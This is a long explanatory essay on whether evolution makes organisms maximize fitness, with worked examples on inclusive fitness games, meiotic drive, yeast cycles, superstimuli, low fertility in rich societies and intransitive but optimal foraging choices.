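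Okasha and Paternotte point out that a behavioral ecologist who wants to know whether evolved animals are close to optimal has to assume that the range of available traits is wide enough and that genetics won't stop the best one from taking over. Grafen's links support neither assumption, because they would hold even if cases like sickle cell were common. Okasha and Paternotte find it plausible that such cases are exceptions, given how well optimality research has done. But then the success of that research, rather than Grafen's links, justifies the assumption that they are exceptions.

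The links have no bearing on the direction of change either, since they hold both for the cycling lizards and for a species whose eyes improve steadily over a million years.

### Social behavior

Inclusive fitness is the usual candidate for what social organisms maximize. Okasha and Martens (2016) test this idea with games in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*. They first work out when a behavior spreads by natural selection, then when the same behavior is a Nash equilibrium for imaginary rational players with a given utility function. If the conditions match, selection makes organisms act as if they maximized that function. Paternotte (2020) explains and extends this method in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*.

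Let an altruist give its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and let r be their relatedness. The first utility function is an individual's own payoff plus r times its partner's. When both partners are altruists, each has a utility of (b − c)(1 + r). If one switches to selfishness, its utility becomes b − rc. Altruism is therefore an equilibrium when (b − c)(1 + r) > b − rc, which simplifies to rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, so in this game altruism is an equilibrium under exactly the condition in which selection favors it.

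The game can also include a bonus d that each partner receives if both are altruists, as when two hunters catch more than twice what one does. Suppose b is 0.3, c and d are both 0.2, and r is one half. When altruists are rare, an altruist still meets another about half the time, because its partner is a relative. It gains 0.3 in those meetings and loses 0.2 in the others, for an average gain of 0.05. Selfish individuals gain almost nothing, so altruism spreads. But a rational player with this utility function who faces a selfish partner gets −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05 from helping and 0 from refusing. It refuses, so universal selfishness is an equilibrium for such players, even though selection moves the population away from it.

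In 1979, Grafen proposed a different function that works in both games. It is (1 − r) times the individual's actual payoff, plus r times the payoff it would have had if its partner had acted the same way. An altruist with a selfish partner then has 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05, so helping is worthwhile. Paternotte proves that this function gives the right answer in every game between two individuals with two actions. So these organisms behave as if they maximized something, although it would be an odd goal for an animal to have.

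Levin and Grafen correctly reply that the first function isn't Hamilton's inclusive fitness, because it includes what the partner's help contributed. But their finding that inclusive fitness is maximized in such games depends on the animals being able to mix the two behaviors, and some traits may not allow mixing.

Paternotte believes that Grafen's 1979 function fails when there are three actions. In his game, individuals can cooperate fully, partly or not at all. At a relatedness of one quarter, full cooperators do better than non-cooperators only when the cooperative gene has a frequency above one third, whereas the function makes full cooperation an equilibrium at any relatedness. These results don't seem to conflict. A behavior is an equilibrium if it does at least as well as the alternatives once almost everyone has adopted it, and full cooperation in his game meets that condition at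 any relatedness. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the function works with three actions.

Lehmann and Rousset also show that selection can maximize a function that explains little. In their model, an individual has probability z of sacrificing its own reproduction, and an altruistic neighbor increases a survivor's fecundity. Fecundity is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + a·zₙ), where zₙ is the neighbor's value of z and a is the strength of the help. Selection takes the population to the value of z that maximizes log(1 − z) + R·log(1 + az), where R is relatedness. If a is 5 and R is one half, z settles at 0.2, and average fecundity is 1.6 times the baseline. Average fecundity would be higher, at 1.8 times the baseline, if every individual had a z of 0.4, and any single individual would have the most offspring with a z of 0. Selection therefore maximizes neither average fecundity nor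 the individual's own. It does maximize the formula with the two logarithms, but Lehmann and Rousset can find no clear biological meaning for them.

In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) model a population that lives in separate patches, where relatives also compete with one another. They ask what individuals appear to maximize when no mutant can invade, and find no simple and general goal function. Selection there maximizes invasion fitness, the long-run success of a rare gene's lineage, which depends on many generations and so isn't a property of any one individual.

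When selection is weak, meaning that a behavior makes only a small difference to reproduction, individuals should in theory act as if they were maximizing something. They would act as if they valued a combination of their own payoff, the payoff the group would have if everyone acted as they do, and their advantage over local rivals. Many everyday choices meet this condition, but the choice to die for one's nestmates may not.

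### Conflict inside the organism

The discussion so far has assumed that all of an organism's genes have the same chance of reaching its offspring. When they don't, selection can spread a gene that makes its carriers worse off. In meiotic drive, a gene gets into more than the usual 50% of the eggs or sperm of an animal that carries one copy. Suppose a gene gets into 90%, and that one copy reduces the animal's number of offspring by 20% and two copies by 40%. While the gene is rare, it reaches 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 offspring for every one that an unaffected animal has, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary gene in a single copy. Its frequency therefore grows by 44% per generation.

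With these numbers, the gene keeps spreading until every animal has two copies and 40% fewer offspring than its ancestors had. One normal copy would raise an animal's fitness from 0.6 to 0.8, but the normal version can't spread again because it gets into only 10% of that animal's eggs or sperm. Grafen's links exclude this case by requiring fair inheritance. In real animals, a gene elsewhere in the genome that suppressed this one would usually spread.

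An experiment on yeast shows what can happen when the conflict involves a virus instead. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied one of about 600 yeast populations that had evolved in the laboratory for 1,000 generations. They had frozen samples along the way, so they could compete ancestors directly against their descendants. Cells from generation 335 were 3.8% fitter than the original ancestor, and cells from generation 1,000 were 1.2% fitter than those from generation 335. The latest cells should have been about 5% fitter than the ancestor, but they often lost to it.

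The ancestral yeast carried a virus that passes from mother cell to daughter and produces both a toxin and immunity to that toxin. By generation 335 the virus no longer made the toxin, and by generation 1,000 the cells had lost the immunity too. Losing immunity did no harm until the cells competed with the thawed ancestor, which still made the toxin. The latest cells lost to the ancestor when it was common enough for its toxin to build up, but could win if they started out in large enough numbers. When the researchers removed the virus from the ancestor, the latest cells were 4.3% fitter at every starting frequency, so the yeast's own genes had improved.

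The virus lost its toxin because of competition within cells. When Buskirk and colleagues put the original virus and a mutant into the same yeast cells, every line they followed lost the ability to kill. The mutations had no measurable effect on the host's fitness. By generation 1,000, about half of the 142 populations they tested had lost some or all of their killing ability, and about 10% had lost both the toxin and the immunity.

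The latest cells beat the intermediate ones, the intermediate ones beat the ancestor, and the ancestor, if common enough, beats the latest. No fixed number attached to each type can reproduce this cycle, just as no utility function can represent circular preferences. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, doubt that the virus is essential to such a cycle, since ordinary mutations in a single lineage could also produce one.

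Such circles may be uncommon within a lineage. Buskirk and colleagues know of no other well-established case, and in *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, all but a handful of evolved strains did better than their own ancestors against a common rival.

### Replies to the skeptics

The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be one, and a mutation that gave resistance without disease would set the streetcar moving again. Branching points are also temporary stops, since mutants can invade them. The final stop, he argues, is a Nash equilibrium, where mutants can no longer do better. If so, each individual ends up responding as well as it can to the others, although average fitness may still be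 low, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Whether real populations reach the final stop depends on how fast useful mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same. The theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expect optimal outcomes only if selection on the trait stays constant throughout the slow series of genetic changes. In a species that has just colonized a new habitat, they expect a short-term equilibrium instead. The streetcar argument is therefore a good reason to expect near-optimal traits for old, stable problems, such as focusing light, but a weaker reason to expect near-optimal behavior in a contest whose rules keep changing. Grafen can't use the argument, because his proofs assume that there are no mutations.

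Birch would give up on universal principles and look for ones that hold under stated conditions. A theorist could start from a particular optimization problem and ask what mating system, mutation rate and social structure would lead selection to solve it. The skeptics' results could then help biologists infer past conditions. If selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions, and a trait turns out to bring an animal close to its maximum fitness, those conditions probably held while the trait evolved. To make this inference, biologists must measure how close the animal is without assuming that selection has optimized it.

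## The case that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness

The third view of the evidence starts from the fact that a trait can be close to optimal in old, stable conditions and far from optimal in new ones. The anthropologists John Tooby and Donald Symons and the psychologist Leda Cosmides hold that an organism runs mechanisms that increased its ancestors' fitness, rather than pursuing fitness itself. These mechanisms still serve it well only where the present resembles the past.

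In *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) argue that natural selection can favor one inherited mechanism over another but cannot adjust what a particular animal does in a particular situation. They compare behavior with digestion. Selection produced teeth, stomach acid and an absorbent gut, and digestion is what happens when these meet food. In the same way, selection produced nervous systems, and behavior is what happens when they receive information. An animal's genes are fixed at conception, so a situation that none of its ancestors met cannot have shaped them. How well the animal handles a situation should therefore depend on how common that situation was among its ancestors, how long it kept recurring, and how much it affected reproduction.

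An animal that maximizes fitness and one that executes adaptations should behave the same way in the surroundings their ancestors lived in. In new surroundings, the maximizer should change its behavior to suit whatever now increases its reproduction, whereas the adaptation-executer should keep responding to the old cues. A common objection is that an animal can fit both descriptions, just as a chess computer both executes instructions and plays to win, because fitness explains why the animal has the mechanism that produces its behavior. This is a fair point about ancestral surroundings, but it doesn't remove the difference in what the two descriptions predict in new ones.

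### Why fitness makes a poor internal goal

Cosmides and Tooby argue that no animal could use fitness itself as a goal, so selection could not have avoided this problem by giving animals that goal and the ability to learn what serves it. They ask how a person would choose between eating fruit and eating feces if their only standard were the number of grandchildren they had by the end of life, a rough measure of fitness.

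A person who chose foods by their effect on fitness would have to wait two generations for the result, and would have nothing to compare it with, having lived only one life. Watching other people helps little, because many other things affect how many grandchildren they have. Suppose people average four grandchildren, with a standard deviation of four, and eating fruit adds 5%, or 0.2 of a grandchild. An observer would have to follow about 3,200 people on each diet before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Natural selection can act on differences this small because it operates on a whole population for hundreds of generations. Each person inherits the result as a dislike of the smell of dung, which works from the first meal. The smell isn't intrinsically bad, since dung flies find it attractive.

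Fitness also gives no general signal of error, because what counts as a mistake differs between kinds of situation. An animal should avoid its close relatives when choosing a mate, but help them when rb > c. It should ask them first when it needs help, and keep away from them when it has a contagious disease. An animal that learned only that avoiding relatives as mates raised its fitness would not know whether to avoid them in other situations. It also could not test every possible action, because there are endlessly many and some situations, such as a tiger's charge, leave no time to compare them. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, compares a mind whose only rule is to maximize its offspring to a chess program that consists only of the rule "win".

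Selection can most easily attach desire to things that brains already register. Animals could taste sweetness, feel cold and hear a crying infant for millions of years before anyone had a concept of genetic relatedness. Even a very intelligent ancestor could not have wanted to maximize its inclusive fitness, because the concept did not yet exist.

These arguments prove somewhat less than Cosmides and Tooby claim. They show that fitness can't be an animal's only guide, but an animal that understood enough, as people today do, could still value descendants for their own sake and treat sweetness as a mere clue. Similarly, a chess program can contain the rule for winning and use rules of thumb for judging positions to help it win. Cosmides and Tooby also conclude that the mind must contain many specialized mechanisms, such as one for choosing food and another for recognizing kin. A general learner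 with a few inherited pleasures and aversions might do many of the same things. The adaptation-executer view doesn't depend on this question, because such a learner would also pursue pleasures rather than fitness.

### Proxies and superstimuli

An animal can detect proxies such as sweetness immediately with simple senses. Newly hatched herring gulls, for example, peck at a red dot on their parent's beak, and the parent responds by bringing up food. The chick can do this without any concept of a parent or of food. It needs only a tendency to peck at red dots, because the dots its ancestors saw were nearly always on an adult gull's beak.

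An experimenter can exploit a proxy by exaggerating the cue to make a superstimulus, an artificial object that gets a stronger response than the natural one. In the mid-twentieth century the ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. He also found that shorebirds called oystercatchers preferred a giant artificial egg to their own.

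Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz also studied how a greylag goose recovers an egg that has rolled out of its nest. The goose stretches out its neck, hooks its bill over the egg and pulls the egg back. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose keeps drawing its bill back over the empty ground. In the goose's evolutionary past, eggs did not disappear mid-movement, so there was no selection for stopping.

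These bird experiments show how the mechanisms work, but they are weak evidence against maximization. The goose loses only a few seconds, and few birds ever encounter an experimenter's giant egg. The human taste for sugar matters more, because the new conditions are widespread and the mistake can be harmful. Our ancestors were often short of calories, and sweet foods such as ripe fruit supplied them. If taste tracked health directly, a person who lived on cheap sweets and lacked vitamins should start to find lettuce delicious and sweets dull. This mostly doesn't happen, and AI researchers often cite the taste for sugar to illustrate how a training process can instill a goal other than the one it rewards. Taste can respond to need, since many animals crave salt when they run short of it. But their ancestors often ran short of salt, so this flexibility is itself an adaptation to ancestral conditions.

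Symons describes fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, whose neighbors had recently introduced them to tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious harm to their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day to get enough tobacco and cannabis to last 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up many chances to earn food and goods, even though men with more goods were more likely to obtain wives. Symons saw no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive. It acts on brain chemistry that evolved for other purposes, so studying it can help researchers find out what those purposes were.

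The Efe also show that mismatch, the gap between the environment in which a trait evolved and the one in which it now operates, occurs outside industrial cities. Symons counts an environment as new if even one feature to which a species is adapted has moved outside that feature's historical range.

### The dispute with Darwinian anthropologists

In the 1980s, the anthropologists Paul Turke and Laura Betzig, the biologist Richard Alexander and others studied whether people's customs and choices helped them to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call this approach the correspondence program, because it looks for a match between present behavior and present fitness. They quote the biologist Austin Hughes, who wrote that any biological explanation of a widespread current behavior must lie in what it contributes to inclusive fitness now. They also quote Robin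 Dunbar, who suggested that social systems vary because people apply a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances.

Tooby and Cosmides think this approach mistakes the "goal" of evolution for the goal of the organism. They accept that behavior often matches present fitness, but think the match needs explaining. In their view, it occurs only because the animal has some adaptation and present conditions still resemble those in which the adaptation evolved.

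The anthropologists did find matches. Turke and Betzig (1985) took a census of all 446 inhabitants of Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll, and concluded from interviews and observation that the islanders valued wealth and status and sought them whenever possible. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* cites their work as one of several studies of small-scale societies in which wealth or status was associated with having more children.

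Symons replies that such correlations are weak evidence about the mind. Among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, Napoleon Chagnon found that men who had killed had more children, on average, than men of the same age who hadn't. Turke saw this as evidence for an evolved tendency in Yanomamo men to seek a reputation for fierceness. But Chagnon had measured killing, not reputation, and many psychological mechanisms could produce the same correlation. Symons also doubts that the Yanomamo have any complex mental mechanism that other people lack. Such a mechanism requires many genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles them in every generation, so they would rarely come together in one person unless nearly everyone had them.

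An adaptation can even correlate negatively with reproduction. If fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers might still have the fewest children, because they are the sickest.

Symons is more critical of a study of Tibetan families in which one woman marries several men. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook concluded that such marriages increased reproduction under certain conditions, including landed estates, monasteries and taxes. None of these existed long enough to shape an adaptation. Crook and Crook explained the result by a general human tendency to learn what is adaptive. Symons thinks they would have kept this idea even if the marriages had reduced reproduction, so their figures didn't really test it.

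Symons is right that counting children is a poor way to discover how a mind works, but it is a good way to find out whether people maximize fitness in new conditions. Turke suggested that consciousness evolved to handle novel social situations by letting people imagine different outcomes. If it does this in the service of fitness, people should reproduce successfully even in societies unlike any in the past. Alexander held that culture tracks the interests of the genes much more closely than we might have imagined, though not precisely. Symons complains that this is too vague to test, because researchers can credit any degree of adaptiveness they find to some adaptive mechanism.

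### Small families in rich societies

The largest test is the fall in birth rates. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, report that fertility began to fall in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand between 1880 and 1920, and in much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East between 1965 and 1985. In many rich countries it fell below the roughly two children per woman that keep a population constant. Symons points out that people choose this knowingly, since most know similar couples who have raised many more children, and few want to copy them.

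Having fewer children can be consistent with maximizing fitness, because in most species parents face a trade-off between the number of offspring and the amount they can invest in each. Many birds adjust their clutch size to conditions, which tends to maximize the number of surviving young. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of such a trade-off in people, using church records of three generations of Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It compares the number of children each woman had with how many survived to reproduce and how many grandchildren she had. Because of the trade-off, the number of births alone was not a reliable measure of a woman's fitness.

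So the test is whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations. If a couple has four children who have an average of 1.8 children each, the couple ends up with 7.2 grandchildren. A couple with two children would need those two to have an average of 3.6 each to match this, so extra schooling and a larger inheritance would have to double the next generation's fertility.

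In a 1995 study, Kaplan's group looked for this effect among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, by asking whether the men's small families maximized their number of grandchildren. Children from smaller families did have more education and higher incomes, but the men did not gain grandchildren by having fewer children.

In *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013) use Swedish data on more than 10,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants. They note that in rich countries, people with many siblings tend to do worse at school and earn less throughout adulthood, and that their descendants are also at a disadvantage. In a 2012 study of the same cohort, Goodman, Lawson and Ilona Koupil found that small families led to richer and better-educated descendants, but not to more descendants.

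Both studies are observational. Couples with large families differ from others in many ways, and a preference for many children may run in families. The children of large families would then have many children for that reason, which could hide some of the harm of growing up with many siblings. But that harm would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

A defender of maximization can also argue that two or three generations are too few to judge by, because wealthy families might survive a rare famine or war that wipes out poorer ones. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of low fertility were theoretical accounts of whether it could be adaptive in the long run. A long-run advantage is hard to believe for present-day families. If one line has half as many children per person as another for four generations, it ends up with one sixteenth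 as many descendants, and its members would have to be 16 times as likely to survive a disaster just to make the two lines equal. Researchers still disagree. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025) gives both the view that parents with few children are maximizing those children's long-term reproductive success and the view that having more children and investing less in each leaves more descendants.

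Contraception is only part of the explanation for the decline. It separates sex, the proxy, from reproduction, but birth rates in Europe began to fall decades before the contraceptive pill, and people had to want fewer children to use any method.

Kaplan and colleagues instead trace the change to the economics of hunting and gathering. Human foragers depend on foods that take years of skill to obtain. Their children eat more food than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood, whereas chimpanzees produce as much as they eat after about age six. Parents who invested more in each child where skill was more valuable would have had an advantage. All of a forager's wealth is food, and a well-fed woman who has stopped breastfeeding conceives again sooner, so extra food led to more children without anyone planning it.

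Money broke the link between resources and fertility, because a woman's ovaries don't respond to how much money she has. The returns to skills gained through schooling also seem to have no upper limit, so the old tendency to invest in children and in oneself leads people to study longer, start families later and aim for about two children. Some wait too long and have fewer children than they wanted. Because birth control is effective, few couples have more than they planned, so the average falls below two.

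Low fertility is a clear case of adaptation-execution, because evolved responses that once increased fitness now reduce it. Kaplan and colleagues found a good deal of support for their predictions in a national survey and in the Albuquerque data. They do not consider these tests definitive, since they ran some of the analyses before developing the hypotheses. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists their theory with others that treat low fertility as not adaptive, including the simpler idea that evolution has not had time to catch up with contraception.

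The relationship between wealth and number of children fits this account. According to *Disentangling wealth effects*, studies have often found that richer people have more children in small-scale societies, especially where wealth means food. In societies that depend on markets, numerous studies have found no relationship or a negative one. People seem to have kept pursuing wealth and status after these stopped leading to more children.

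### Fitness maximization as the null hypothesis

Some evolutionary biologists think researchers should still start by assuming that people, like all organisms, behave in ways that reveal inclusive-fitness maximization as their ultimate goal. They call this the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence goes against it. They don't claim that people are aware of this goal or achieve the highest possible fitness. They think people are largely free to act on their desires but can't choose them, because selection shaped what we find pleasant, such as food, sex, friendship and security, and what we find unpleasant, such as hunger, pain and social exclusion.

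This starting point lets researchers make predictions before they see the data. An adaptationist, by contrast, has to know what past environments were like, and may be tempted to invent an ancestral environment that makes any puzzling behavior look sensible. For this reason, Hughes argues that appealing to past advantages is a weak method.

If the null hypothesis means that people's behavior maximizes their fitness today, the low birth rates of rich societies are strong evidence against it. Its supporters can retreat to the claim that people maximize the fitness they would expect if the world were still as it was for their ancestors. This fits the low birth rates, but it no longer differs much from the view of Tooby, Cosmides and Symons, since the list of pleasant and unpleasant things is a list of proxies. The weaker claim also risks explaining everything, because its supporters can attribute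 any harmful behavior to outdated expectations. To avoid this, they must state which ancestral conditions they have in mind and find independent evidence for them, and adaptationists must do the same.

### Coherent pursuit of proxies

If people pursue proxies for fitness rather than fitness itself, they may still do so coherently, like an animal that always takes the sweeter food. A couple that always prefers two well-schooled children to four poorly schooled ones has a stable preference, and so does an Efe man who always prefers tobacco to food of the same value.

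An animal's choices could conflict if separate mechanisms govern different kinds of choice. Suppose an animal will accept a minute of danger either for 10 calories of food or for one chance to court a mate. To be consistent, it must value a chance to court at 10 calories. But suppose that in a safe place, where a different mechanism is at work, it gives up 30 calories for the same chance. It could then exchange 30 calories for a chance to court, give up that chance to avoid a minute of danger, and accept a minute of danger for 10 calories. It would end up where it started, but with 20 fewer calories.

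Selection should remove such a conflict if the animal's ancestors often faced all three choices. If they rarely did, the conflict had almost no effect on their fitness and could persist. A new environment that brings the three choices together could then expose it. Some of people's inconsistent choices between gambles may have a similar origin.

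## The case that inconsistent-looking choices can maximize fitness

An animal can also make circular choices, taking A over B, B over C and C over A, without losing fitness. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara of the University of Bristol and their colleagues have built models in which the best available strategy breaks the rules of consistent choice. The choices are circular because the options an animal has now affect how well it will do later.

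### An option held in reserve

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, trace the effect to insurance against a run of bad luck. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, explain the reasoning for a forager that risks both starvation and predators. Places with more food are often more dangerous. A well-fed animal should choose the safer place, and a starving one should go where it is most likely to eat. For an animal in between, the best choice depends on what it could do if it went hungry. If a dangerous place with plenty of food will still be there tomorrow, the animal can choose the safer place today and go to the dangerous one only if it is starving.

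A two-day example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a circle. Fitness here is the chance of being alive at the end. A small bird has enough fat to survive one day without food but not two. There are three places where it might feed:

- The thicket has no predators, and the bird has a 20% chance of finding food there in a day.
- At the hedge, a predator kills the bird with a probability of 20%. If it survives, it has a 40% chance of finding food.
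- In the field, the risk of death is 25%, and a survivor has a 90% chance of finding food.

Places that are open to the bird today stay open tomorrow, and the others stay closed. Suppose the thicket and the hedge are open. If the bird eats today, it can spend tomorrow in the thicket and is sure to survive. If it doesn't, it has to eat tomorrow, and its best chance is at the hedge, where it survives and finds food with a probability of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Going to the thicket today therefore gives it a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.456 chance of surviving both days. Going to the hedge gives 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.32) = 0.474, which is better. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these chances of survival:

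| Places open | Thicket today | Hedge today | Field today | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket and hedge | 45.6% | 47.4% | | Hedge |
| Thicket and field | 74.0% | | 72.6% | Thicket |
| Hedge and field | | 58.0% | 59.1% | Field |
| All three | 74.0% | 64.4% | 72.6% | Thicket |

The bird should choose the hedge over the thicket, the thicket over the field, and the field over the hedge. These choices violate transitivity, yet any other choice would lower its chance of survival. They also violate regularity. If the field becomes available alongside the hedge and the thicket, the bird should switch from the hedge to the thicket, even though it doesn't go to the field today. Having the field available tomorrow raises its chance of surviving that day hungry from 32% to 67.5%, so it can spend today in the thicket, which is safe but has little food.

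The circle depends on places staying open. If all three were open tomorrow regardless of what the bird found today, the thicket would score 74.0%, the field 72.6% and the hedge 64.4% in every comparison, and the choices would be transitive. Biologists call this persistence autocorrelation, meaning that conditions close together in time or space tend to be alike. Fawcett and colleagues stress that without it, the presence of one option would not change the value of another. They use this point against an earlier model by Waksberg and colleagues, in which irregular choosers outcompeted rational ones without any autocorrelation. That model did not let an animal's choice depend on its energy reserves, so it left out the best decision rule. Persistence need not be complete, however. Pete Trimmer, also of the Bristol group, found that the conditions under which an optimal animal violates regularity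 can be broader when options do not always last.

### When other food makes time costly

The bird's best choice above depends on how hungry it is. In 2014 McNamara and colleagues showed that violations can occur even if the animal's condition never changes and it maximizes its long-run rate of food gain, which stands in for fitness. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result needs only two assumptions. The options available now must indicate which ones are likely in the near future, and at least one option must take a different amount of time to handle from the others.

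Suppose a thrush eats three foods. A beetle gives 3 calories and takes 1 minute to eat. A snail gives 6 calories but takes 4 minutes, because the bird has to break the shell. Berries give a steady 2 calories a minute, and the thrush can stop eating them at any time. Beetles and snails turn up together, and another bird takes whichever one the thrush leaves. The next ones arrive an average of 8 minutes after the thrush finishes the one it chose. A food that is around now will stay around, or keep returning, for a long time.

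If the thrush has beetles and berries, it can eat a beetle in 1 minute and then berries for 8 minutes, which gives 3 + 16 = 19 calories in 9 minutes, or 2.11 a minute. Eating only berries gives 2. With beetles and snails but no berries, it has to wait 8 minutes without food after each meal. Beetles then give 3 calories in 9 minutes and snails give 6 in 12. The long-run rates, in calories a minute, are:

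| Foods around | Take every beetle | Take every snail | Eat only berries | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles and berries | 2.11 | | 2.00 | Beetle |
| Berries and snails | | 1.83 | 2.00 | Berries |
| Beetles and snails | 0.33 | 0.50 | | Snail |
| All three | 2.11 | 1.83 | 2.00 | Beetle |

The thrush should choose beetles over berries, berries over snails, and snails over beetles. It should also switch from snails to beetles when berries appear, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A snail gives 3 more calories than a beetle but takes 3 more minutes. The thrush could gain 6 calories in those minutes when berries are available, but little when they aren't.

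The University of Bristol gives a human parallel. A small property developer buys, renovates and sells one house at a time, and some houses take longer to renovate than others. The developer might prefer house B if only A and B were for sale, but A if C were also available. Similarly, if someone prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple, we cannot tell from this whether they should prefer the orange to the apple.

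Absent food can matter too, because, as McNamara and colleagues point out, a better option may soon reappear. If the thrush's best food is missing but usually returns within a few minutes, the thrush should not start on a snail, because it would still be breaking the shell when the better food came back.

### Rules adapted to changing surroundings

In a typical choice experiment, the options on one trial do not predict the options on the next. An animal may still respond as if they did, because they did for its ancestors. Such a decision rule is ecologically rational, meaning that it performs well in the environment to which it is adapted, regardless of how it performs elsewhere. A similar argument applies to impatience. Animals often choose a small reward now over a larger one later, and get less food as a result. Stephens and colleagues argue that these choices can maximize the rate of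 energy gain, but only in natural foraging (recounted in Seinstra, 2017).

Fawcett and colleagues extend this reasoning to several other biases. One is state-dependent valuation, in which an animal prefers a food it first found rewarding when hungry. In laboratory studies, birds, insects and fish keep this preference even when the alternative is equally profitable, and sometimes when it is more profitable. Evolutionary simulations show that the preference should evolve where conditions change slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between the two, and animals cannot directly perceive which they are in.

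For example, one plant might yield 4 units of food a day in poor seasons and 10 in rich ones, while another yields 2 and 12. Both average 7. But an animal that needs 3 units a day starves on the second plant in a poor season, while in a rich season it gives up only 2 units it can spare by choosing the first. Low reserves are a sign that the season is poor. If food eaten when hungry counts three times as much in what the animal learns, the first plant scores (3 × 4 + 10) / 4 = 5.5 and the second (3 × 2 + 12) / 4 = 4.5, so the animal learns to prefer the plant that keeps it alive. When an experimenter makes an animal hungry before giving it one of two equal foods, its hunger is no longer a sign of a poor season, but the learning rule still gives that food extra weight.

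An animal shows a contrast effect when its response to present conditions depends on whether earlier ones were better or worse. Honeybees that expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% one than bees that have only known 20%. A simple theory of rational choice predicts that the two groups will behave alike, since they now face the same source. But if an animal is unsure how its surroundings change, its past is evidence about the future. A bee that has known rich sources has more reason to expect another, and so less reason to stay with a poor one. Standard laboratory demonstrations of contrast effects remove any link between past and future conditions.

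Optimism can increase fitness when danger persists. Suppose an animal must survive 30 days before it can breed. Predators are scarce in half of all years and numerous in the other half, and the animal cannot tell which kind of year it is. A bold animal feeds in the open, and its chance of surviving a day is 99% when predators are scarce and 80% when they are numerous. A cautious animal eats less, and its chances are 98% and 90%. Averaged over the two kinds of year, the cautious animal is more likely to survive any single day, at 94% against 89.5%. Over 30 days, however, the bold animal survives 37% of the time and the cautious one 29%. Neither is likely to survive a dangerous year, so their overall survival depends mostly on how they do in safe years. If the number of predators varied independently from day to day, the cautious animal would survive more often, 16% of the time against 4%.

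The bold animal behaves as if it underestimated the danger, but it could know the odds exactly and still do best by feeding in the open. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. The bold animal's behavior looks like an outcome bias only if we judge it by one day's survival.

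Changes in conditions between generations can favor either optimism or pessimism. In one scenario, animals live in separate patches, each of which is sometimes good and sometimes poor. If few offspring move to other patches, a lineage that behaves as if conditions were good dies out when its patch deteriorates, so selection favors behavior suited to poor conditions. If more offspring move, relatives elsewhere can keep the lineage going. If good patches also stay good for several generations, descendants there multiply quickly, and behavior suited to good conditions has the larger effect on long-run fitness. The theory therefore predicts that the direction of the bias depends on how many offspring move and how long conditions last.

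Fawcett and colleagues also apply the argument to placebos. A sick animal may do well to delay a taxing immune response until conditions improve, so a sugar pill might trigger recovery by falsely signaling that they have improved. A general response to outside cues could be adaptive if the cues are usually reliable, even though responding to the pill isn't.

### Single choices and lifetime strategies

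The animals in McNamara and colleagues' paper and in Trimmer's each maximize one number, such as their chance of survival or their long-run rate of gain. That number consistently ranks all whole strategies, of the form "take snails when there are no berries and beetles when there are". So it seems too strong to say that violations of transitivity and independence undermine rational choice theory, as McNamara and colleagues do in their abstract, or to say much the same of utility theory, as Trimmer does. Fawcett and colleagues, who include McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, accept this. They write that the axioms apply to one-off choices, which can be choices between decision rules for a whole lifetime. The choices that experimenters observe are steps within such a rule.

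The economist Herbert Gintis made a similar reply to the 2014 paper. According to the Santa Fe Institute (2014), he argued that the choices only seem to violate the rules, because there are really more than three options. "A snail when there are berries" and "a snail when there are none" are different options, because they lead to different amounts of food over the following hour. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* regards most violations that selection seems to favor as unproblematic, because many of them break no axiom when the options are described better.

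Some participants in online discussions of rationality explain these choices in terms of information. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* treats the animals as ordinary utility maximizers whose preferences change because they learn something from which options are present. One participant in *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* goes further and argues that any real menu reveals information, so no physical chooser could satisfy the axiom. Another replies that preferences still satisfy it at any fixed time, when the agent's knowledge is fixed. Information explains part of the effect, but a thrush that already knew everything about its surroundings would still switch from snails to beetles when berries appeared, because the berries change what it can gain.

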